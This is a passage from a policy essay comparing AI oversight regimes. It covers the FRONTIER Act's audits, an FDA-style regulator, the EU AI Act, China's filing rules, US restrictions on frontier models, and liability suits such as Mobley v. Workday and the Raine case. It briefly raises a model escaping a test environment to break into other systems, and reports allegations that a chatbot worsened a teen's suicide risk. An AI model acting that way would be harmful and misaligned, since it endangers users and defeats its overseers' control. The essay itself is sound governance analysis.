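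The bill provides for two kinds of outside examination. An auditor checks each year whether a large developer has followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. For the largest developers, a licensed IVO also judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The careless competitor, whose framework promises "appropriate testing", might pass the audit but fail the IVO's assessment.

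| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers covered | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| How often | Every year from 2028 | Every year | At least every six months |
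| Against what | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether safeguards keep a model's catastrophic risk below its expected benefits |
| Who picks and pays | The developer | The developer | The developer, choosing among licensed IVOs |
| Who in government sees the full report | Nobody has an explicit right to it | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | The Under Secretary, and the Attorney General on request |

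The federal thresholds depend heavily on spending, so they could cover a company that the state laws treat more lightly. A start-up that spent $2 billion on models over three years and earned $100 million would need a federal compliance audit, but its revenue would be too low for the Illinois audit requirement to apply.

The bill sets fairly strict rules on the compliance auditor's payment and access. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, although the developer may forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer then publishes a redacted report. The provisions on what officials receive are untidily drafted. One clause entitles them to a redacted report on request, while another requires the developer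 to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions.

An IVO has a stronger position because the developer may impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the IVO must disclose any serious limit on its access. It sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't use a private preview to negotiate the findings.

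The IVO's standard is hard to apply. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. On a simple reading, the model passes, even though the people who would bear the damage may get few of the benefits. An IVO would also have to estimate the 5%, and current tests are probably not good enough for that.

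### Licences and consequences

To get a licence, an IVO has to explain its benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date, and how it will decide what a developer must correct. The Under Secretary has to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. As in a regulatory market, the government sets the goal and private organisations propose how to check it. But the Under Secretary also writes minimum requirements for assessments and frameworks, and has 180 days to issue the first rules, so the new office would need considerable expertise from the start.

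The bill partly addresses the problem of the careless regulator with a clean record. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fall short of acceptable mitigation. An IVO can keep its licence if it identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored, which gives assessors a reason to report problems.

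IVOs would also have a reason to keep their clients, since the largest developers still choose their own IVO. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, speaks of a "handful" of companies in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). An IVO with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its assessment income if one left. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, which would make an assessor's income depend less on whether developers are satisfied.

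After a critical assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is adequate. The developer must publish a redacted version of the assessment, and it can face penalties of up to $1 million a day if it denies access or fails to file its response.

However, failing to make a recommended correction isn't a violation under the bill. A developer could receive a bad assessment, respond on time with an inadequate plan, and keep selling the model. Breaking its own framework would have clearer consequences, because the bill makes compliance with the framework a legal duty, again with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Federal rules on what a framework must contain could close some of this gap.

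Stronger powers apply when the danger is imminent. The IVO must refer such a case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

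Federal officials, including the President, could limit a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this emergency power. The power wouldn't apply if an IVO found serious weaknesses but no imminent danger.

Even if Congress passed the bill soon, the assessments would take time to begin. The largest developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity for a client. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027 and the Under Secretary licensed the first such IVO that December, developers would have until December 2028. If no applicant qualified, developers would never have to hire one.

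### What the bill would displace

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage them, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* says the clause is aimed at statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, though the word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing laws would survive.

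In exchange, Californians would get a stronger rule for some duties. Under the bill, theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, and developers have 72 hours to report it instead of the 15 days that SB 53 allows for most incidents. But the bill does not delay the displacement of state law, while developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. Read literally, it could stop California enforcing its framework requirement before the federal one begins.

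States could still regulate organisations that use AI, as long as they don't impose duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. New York City could therefore keep requiring the hotel chain to commission a bias audit of its hiring tool.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties. A month later, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted the committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass both chambers before the current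 Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Whom the audits would protect

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives some conditions for judging these designs. A scheme has to examine the mechanisms most likely to cause serious harm, cover the harms that affect people most, and avoid protecting companies more than it protects people. CDT's example of a failure is New York City's hiring audit law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

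The FRONTIER Act does best on the first condition. IVOs would examine a company's practices as well as its models, and would include systems that it uses only internally. A dangerous model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, so an audit limited to released products would miss part of the risk.

The bill does much less about everyday harms. Its audits concern catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53. It would not help the 400 women who applied to the hotel chain, even if the underlying language model caused the gap in selection rates. A supporter could reply that catastrophic risks need specialised assessors and that discrimination law already covers hiring. That is a fair reason for separate schemes, but Congress would still have to decide whether anyone should audit for discrimination.

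On CDT's last condition, the bill gives IVOs unusually broad protection from lawsuits. If a licensed IVO wrongly approved a company's safeguards and a catastrophe followed, people who lost their homes or businesses couldn't sue it. Those who suffered serious injuries, and the families of those who died, could sue only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage without some protection. But an IVO that was merely careless would risk its licence and reputation, and would owe the victims nothing. Victims could still sue the developer, because the bill gives developers no such immunity.

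## The case for a public regulator with power to refuse

The FRONTIER Act would usually let a developer keep selling a model after a damning assessment. Supporters of a public regulator want the regulator, rather than a private assessor, to have the power to stop the sale. An auditor sees only what a contract or statute entitles it to see, while a regulator can demand evidence and punish a company that withholds it. It can also keep a product off the market for everyone, including customers who would accept the risk. If it uses those powers badly, voters can replace the politicians who oversee it. Courts can also compel evidence and ban products, but only after someone sues.

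### An FDA for algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Justice Department, proposed a federal agency with similar power over software. Before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms, a developer would have to show that they were safe and effective for their intended use, and that it had taken satisfactory steps against harmful misuse. Tutt thought most algorithms, such as those that recommend films, were no cause for concern. His 2016 blog post of the same name gives self-driving cars as an example of an application that might need trials before sale.

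Tutt argues that buyers can't judge AI systems, and that even their makers often can't explain a failure. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, IBM's Watson answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities, and its engineers could only guess why. Some harms will be rare or slow to appear, so lawsuits and bad publicity would correct them too late. Tutt wants a single agency because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and because it could attract more of the few experts than fifty states or ten agencies.

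Most of Tutt's case rests on the FDA's history. In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze, without testing the mixture. More than 100 people died, most of them children, and in 1938 Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. But the law didn't specify what tests a company had to run, and it let doctors give patients unapproved drugs if they called it an experiment. The American manufacturer of thalidomide, a sedative, distributed tens of thousands of doses this way before applying for approval. The FDA delayed the application for a year because the company's claims didn't match the results of even cursory animal trials. During that year, evidence emerged that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children worldwide were born with disabilities, but only a handful in the United States. Congress then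 tightened the rules on testing and experimental use.

The comparison with drugs is strongest on the need for evidence. Nobody can predict all of a drug's side effects from its chemical formula, or all of a model's errors from its weights, so both need trials. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the seller. Companies can have legal reasons not to find out what harm their systems might do, but they would need test results to get approval.

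It works less well for deciding what the regulator has approved. Suppose the hotel chain's hiring tool passes 30% of applicants with unbroken work histories and 7.5% of those with a gap. The regulator tests it on a set of CVs in which gaps are equally common among men and women, and gets a perfect impact ratio of 1.0. Among the hotel chain's actual applicants, 160 of the 400 women have a gap and none of the 600 men do. The same, unchanged tool passes 84 women (21%) and 180 men (30%), so the ratio falls to 0.70.

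Drugs also affect patients differently, so the FDA approves them for particular uses. A regulator could approve the tool only for certain jobs and require employers to report their figures. It couldn't do the same for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all its uses.

Software also changes much more often than a pill. The law professor Nicholson Price argued in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* that the FDA should be more adaptive even for medical algorithms. Under his proposal, developers would disclose how their products work, and hospitals and insurers would add evidence from actual use to the agency's own review.

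An AI model can also be harder to withdraw than a drug. A drug company can collect unsold pills, but a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out. For these models, the regulator may only be able to act effectively before publication.

The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that approval could turn into "check-box certification" and distract from laws that agencies can already enforce. Tutt concedes that concentrating authority in one agency risks capture by industry, but expects inaction if authority stays divided.

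Tutt also wanted the agency to have some independence from politics. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended Congress's ability to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Court is sacrificing expertise to make government easier for the public to understand and hold responsible. An American FDA for algorithms would now answer to voters more directly, through the president, but a president could also dismiss its head for refusing a favoured company's model.

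### What the EU checks before sale

The EU AI Act relies on prior approval much less than Tutt's proposal does. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of photographs for facial recognition databases and, since December 2026, apps that make non-consensual sexual images. High-risk systems may go on sale if they meet detailed requirements. For some others, such as chatbots, the main duty is to make clear to people that they are dealing with AI, and most systems face no new duties.

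The Act calls the developer of a high-risk system its provider, which in the hotel example is the software company that built the hiring tool. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, check its training data for likely biases, build in logging and human oversight, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. It must also give the hotel chain instructions that explain the tool's limits.

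The provider then has to prove all this in a technical file. The file covers what the system is for, what it optimises, the main design choices, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. It also includes signed and dated test reports, accuracy figures for the groups the system is meant to be used on, and a plan for monitoring it after sale. The software company would have to explain, for example, why it chose to predict which applicants a manager would interview rather than which would do the job well.

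The company must keep the file for ten years, but it doesn't routinely send it to a regulator. Who examines it before sale depends on the kind of system:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
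| AI safety parts of products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices | Usually the notified body that checks the product |

A provider that assesses itself checks its quality management, technical file and development process against the Act. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, for most listed uses, registers the system in an EU database. The hiring tool could therefore go on sale without anyone outside the software company looking at its results for women.

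A notified body reviews a system much more thoroughly. It examines the provider's quality management and technical file, gets access to the training and test data, and can demand further tests or run its own. If other reasonable means don't give it enough evidence, it can ask for access to the trained model. The provider can't sell the system without the notified body's certificate. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so this part of the Act is more like independent audit than like the FDA. When police, immigration or asylum authorities are to use a biometric system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

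Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows them, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover, so the engineers who write them decide much of what the Act means in practice. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management. Until the others exist, providers of biometric systems can't use them to avoid an outside examination. The missing standards are also one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

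### Withdrawal after sale

Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities take over. Anyone who thinks a provider or deployer has broken the Act can complain to them, and providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days.

An authority investigating the hiring tool could demand the technical file and the data used to train and test it. It could ask for the source code if the other evidence wasn't enough. If it found that the tool broke the rules, it would order the software company to fix, withdraw or recall it, normally in no more than 15 working days. If the company didn't act, the authority could take the tool off its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objected within three months, every member state would have to restrict the tool. An authority can also order changes to a system that meets every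 requirement but still endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

These are real powers to remove a product, but an authority has to find the problem first. The Act makes that easier because the provider must already have the evidence on file. But it doesn't require anyone in government to read that file if nobody has complained about the system.

The Commission itself regulates general-purpose models. All providers of these models must document them and summarise their training data, with some exemptions for open-source releases. The heaviest duties apply to models that pose systemic risks. The Act presumes a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Developers of these models must notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious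 incidents, but they don't need permission to release the models.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an interface or to the source code. It can then request that the developer change the model's safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

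The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, gives misleading information or refuses access. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for a violation of SB 53. The Commission had not yet opened a formal investigation of Anthropic or OpenAI by early December 2026, when Bloomberg reported that it planned to.

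### China's filing system

China comes closer than the EU to checking AI services before the public can use them. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company offering generative AI to the Chinese public must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The measures don't apply to systems that a company or laboratory develops and uses but doesn't offer to the public.

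A technical standard from February 2024 requires assessors to put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it is supposed to answer. Without that last limit, a developer could pass with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

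The thresholds are clearer than anything in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But the first risk on the standard's list, before discrimination and other harms, is content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the state. A model can therefore fail because it discusses politics too freely.

The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes vetting models before release, says China turned a registration process into a licensing regime and now has a veto over what chatbots may say. It fears the same in Washington, where officials could demand concessions that have little to do with safety if a company couldn't earn money from a model until the White House approved it. This is a serious objection to a secret or purely discretionary veto. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce the danger, though China's example shows that clear criteria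 aren't enough when they are political and voters can't remove the people who set them.

### Licensing without a licensing law

American officials were using Tutt's analogy by spring 2026. Just Security, a law and policy publication, reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". In May President Trump withdrew a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it would slow American companies competing with China. He signed a revised order on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, the only major change was cutting the pre-release review from 90 days to 30.

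The review was voluntary. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and a second article in Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the version open to the public. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, probably because an online service can't easily tell which users are foreigners. Both became available again on 1 July.

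On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company complied but objected to making such government control over access permanent. The government approved a broad launch in July.

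In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner had made the full argument earlier in the liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. After what happened to Anthropic, other companies had reason to treat a government request as an order. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI restricted its model.

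The episode supports one part of the case for a regulator, because the government took two models off the market quickly when it thought they were dangerous. The EU's procedures would probably have taken longer. But the government finished its framework for reviewing models in August and refused to publish it, so outsiders can't check whether Mythos and Fable broke any standard that other companies' models met. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the government's attempt to label the company a supply chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests the withdrawal was partly retaliation and calls the arrangement "the worst version" of licensing.

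The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. It warns that without published rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The companies had to answer to what Bovens calls a forum, which did not have to explain its decisions to anyone.

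### Testing institutes are not regulators

Conner asks whether the unpublished framework prevents American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could affect the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models from American companies, sometimes before release.

The institute belongs to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. Both employ specialists who can judge, for instance, how much a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. In 2024 they jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. But the developers gave them access voluntarily, and neither institute has power of its own to stop a release. When the UK government introduced its institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator.

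A developer may show more to testers who can't punish it, and an institute can start work without waiting for a new law. The institute's results can also support a regulator elsewhere in government. Just Security makes this point about the June order, which provides for a government benchmark to show when a model has crossed a dangerous cybersecurity threshold. A regulator would need such a test before it could refuse a model on those grounds.

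Testing alone leaves the decision with the company. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared independent monitoring of Anthropic by the research group METR with the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026) similarly objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

The leading developers also disagree about whether a regulator should be able to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for governing frontier models couldn't block one. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* limits that power to models that pose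 a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and also warns against heavy-handed regulation.

### A power to block training

In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. The legislation would let the government block risky training and would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

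A power over training would apply earlier than any of the EU's powers to restrict or withdraw a model. It would matter most for harm that doesn't depend on a sale, such as thieves stealing the weights of an unreleased model, or the model getting out of a test environment and breaking into other systems. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials suspend a model's development, but only by emergency order when catastrophe is imminent.

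The regulator would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Drug regulators face a similar difficulty when a company asks to begin trials on people. They can't know how the drug will work, so they look at animal results and the safeguards planned for the trial. An AI regulator could ask for results from smaller models and check whether the developer could keep the new weights secure.

Anthropic has applied a version of this to itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve its alignment work. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Anthropic chose both periods and can change them, whereas under Amodei's plan the law would set the wait for every large developer.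 Amodei also wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can exceed in most areas, while the FRONTIER Act would displace some state laws.

These rules would bind Amodei's company along with its competitors, and critics have called the plan regulatory capture. Others think it is too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, and a regulator in Washington can't refuse a training run in China. Lifland would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

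## The case for liability and enforcement of existing law

A judge usually hears a case after somebody has suffered harm, so the argument is about who caused it and who should pay, whereas a regulator deciding whether to block a training run has to predict what a model that doesn't exist yet might do.

Courts also don't have to wait for an AI law, because duties to take reasonable care, not to deceive customers and not to discriminate already apply to hospitals, banks, hotels and chatbot companies. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, even if no official has thought of the danger. Ideally, liability falls on whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. With a chatbot, that is often the developer, who can change the product for everyone, rather than a user in distress.

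The company still has to do some forecasting, though, because the prospect of a lawsuit can't make it guard against a danger that nobody there has noticed.

### Negligence and strict liability in numbers

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test in 1947, under which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm its activity causes, however careful it was.

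Suppose a chatbot has a 5% chance each year of causing $100 million in injuries, and a safeguard costing $2 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. The safeguard would reduce the expected annual loss from $5 million to $1million, preventing $4 million of expected harm for $2 million. A court applying Hand's test would call it negligent to go without the safeguard.

| Expected cost per year | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
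|---|---|---|
| Safeguard | $0 | $2 million |
| Injuries | $5 million | $1 million |
| Company's total under negligence | $5 million | $2 million |
| Company's total under strict liability | $5 million | $3 million |
| Victims' uncompensated loss under negligence | $0 | $1 million |

The company saves money by installing the safeguard under either rule. But under negligence it then owes nothing for the injuries that still happen, so the victims bear those losses. If the chatbot earns $2.5 million a year before safeguard and liability costs, the company makes $0.5 million under negligence and loses $0.5 million under strict liability. Strict liability would therefore push it to withdraw the chatbot, which is the right result only if users don't get much more out of the product than they pay.

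To decide a negligence case, a court has to estimate the 5% and the 1%, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Strict liability avoids that calculation. American product liability is only partly strict, because the injured person must still prove that the product was defective. If the flaw is in the design, many states expect her to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which brings back much of the argument about precautions.

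### Harms that lawsuits miss

The hypothetical hotel chain's hiring tool passed 84 of 400 women. If it had passed women at the same rate as men, 120 would have passed, so 36 women lost a place. But nobody can tell which of the 316 rejected women they were. Each has about an 11% chance of being one of them, but an ordinary civil claim requires her to show that the fault more likely than not caused her loss. Discrimination law partly avoids this problem by letting applicants challenge the selection practice as a whole.

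Each woman's loss is also too small to sue over. Suppose one in ten applicants who reach the recruiter gets a job, and the job is worth $20,000 more to her than her next best option. The gap of nine percentage points then cost each woman $180 on average. No lawyer would take a single claim of that size, though the 400 claims together come to $72,000.

Opaque systems make causation harder to prove. An expert may be unable to reconstruct why a model rejected someone, especially if the developer has since updated it. But chatbots at least leave transcripts, so both sides can usually agree on what the chatbot wrote and argue about its effect.

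A company may not be able to pay for the largest losses. If a developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, the expected damage is $200 million. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on a safeguard that removed the risk entirely. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap if an insurer were willing to cover $20 billion. Without that cover, the threat of being sued is weakest for the catastrophes that worry frontier regulators most.

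### The EU's new product rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a directive from 1985, addresses some of the problems of proof. According to the European Parliament's summary, the new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and extend the definition of a product to software. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists AI systems and software as a service among the products covered. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects, and it remains responsible for updates and for what a system learns after sale, as long as these are under its control.

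An injured person must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

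Another presumption covers technically complex products. If the claimant would face excessive difficulty, even after disclosure, in proving that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, she need only show that this was likely, and the court must then presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which matters for people who sue companies with few test records.

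The safety requirements could include those of the AI Act, which would make a provider's technical file important evidence. But the Act's high-risk rules have been postponed, so claimants will have fewer breaches to cite for now.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss, so the rejected hotel applicant would still have to rely on national equality law. The preamble says that information isn't a product, and chatbot companies will probably argue that a harmful answer is only information.

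A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with some of what this one leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims under national law, including those by victims of discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year.

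### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on hiring tools is against a software vendor rather than an employer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025), he says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and didn't get any offers.

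Workday doesn't employ the people it screens, so the court first had to decide whether employment law applied to it. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be an employer's "agent" if its customers had handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. In July 2024 the court dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but let his claims about unequal outcomes go ahead on the theory that Workday was an agent.

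The same reasoning could make the software company in the hotel example liable alongside the hotel chain. It would be harder to apply to the developer of the underlying language model, which may not know that anyone is using the model to choose receptionists.

In May 2025 the court let Mobley's age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 or over. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that he had to meet only a lenient standard. He had alleged one common policy, the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. In American law, collective actions can deal with claims too small to bring alone, but people still had to find out about this case and join it. The deadline to join was 7 March 2026, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

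Workday has made a legal argument that could end the age claim without anyone examining its software. According to HR Dive, the company argued in January that the federal age discrimination statute protects employees but not job applicants from unintentionally unequal outcomes. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have read the statute that way.

The collective action was still under way in June 2026, when Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law over conduct at Workday's headquarters in the state. People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) describes Workday's objection that California law didn't cover its screening of out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. More than three years after Mobley sued, the main result is that a vendor can't assume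 only its customers are liable.

### The chatbot injury suits

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology that blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. The allegation closely fits Hand's test because, if it is true, the precaution might have cost very little.

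OpenAI mainly disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. Neither point settles the case, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still make things worse, and a manufacturer can be liable for harming someone who was already vulnerable. But the family still has to show that ChatGPT caused his death.

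The family also has to show that ChatGPT is a product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes their claim that ChatGPT was defective because it failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. If a court treats a chatbot's answers as a service or as expression, strict product liability may not apply. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) stresses the importance of this classification, since product law has well-developed claims for bad design and missing warnings.

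An earlier case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, might have answered the question. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let claims of defective design and failure to warn proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the court left open whether the chatbot was a product, and the parties settled before it ruled on the merits. A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial, but it sets no precedent for later cases.

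In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). This lets one judge handle the questions they share. Lawyers filed four more cases in October, including one over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

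Claims by people attacked by a chatbot user are harder to win, because the user's decision comes between the product and the injury. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

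Courts can act much faster when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Four days after she sued, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May and to hand over his chat logs within the week, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

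### Public enforcers and general statutes

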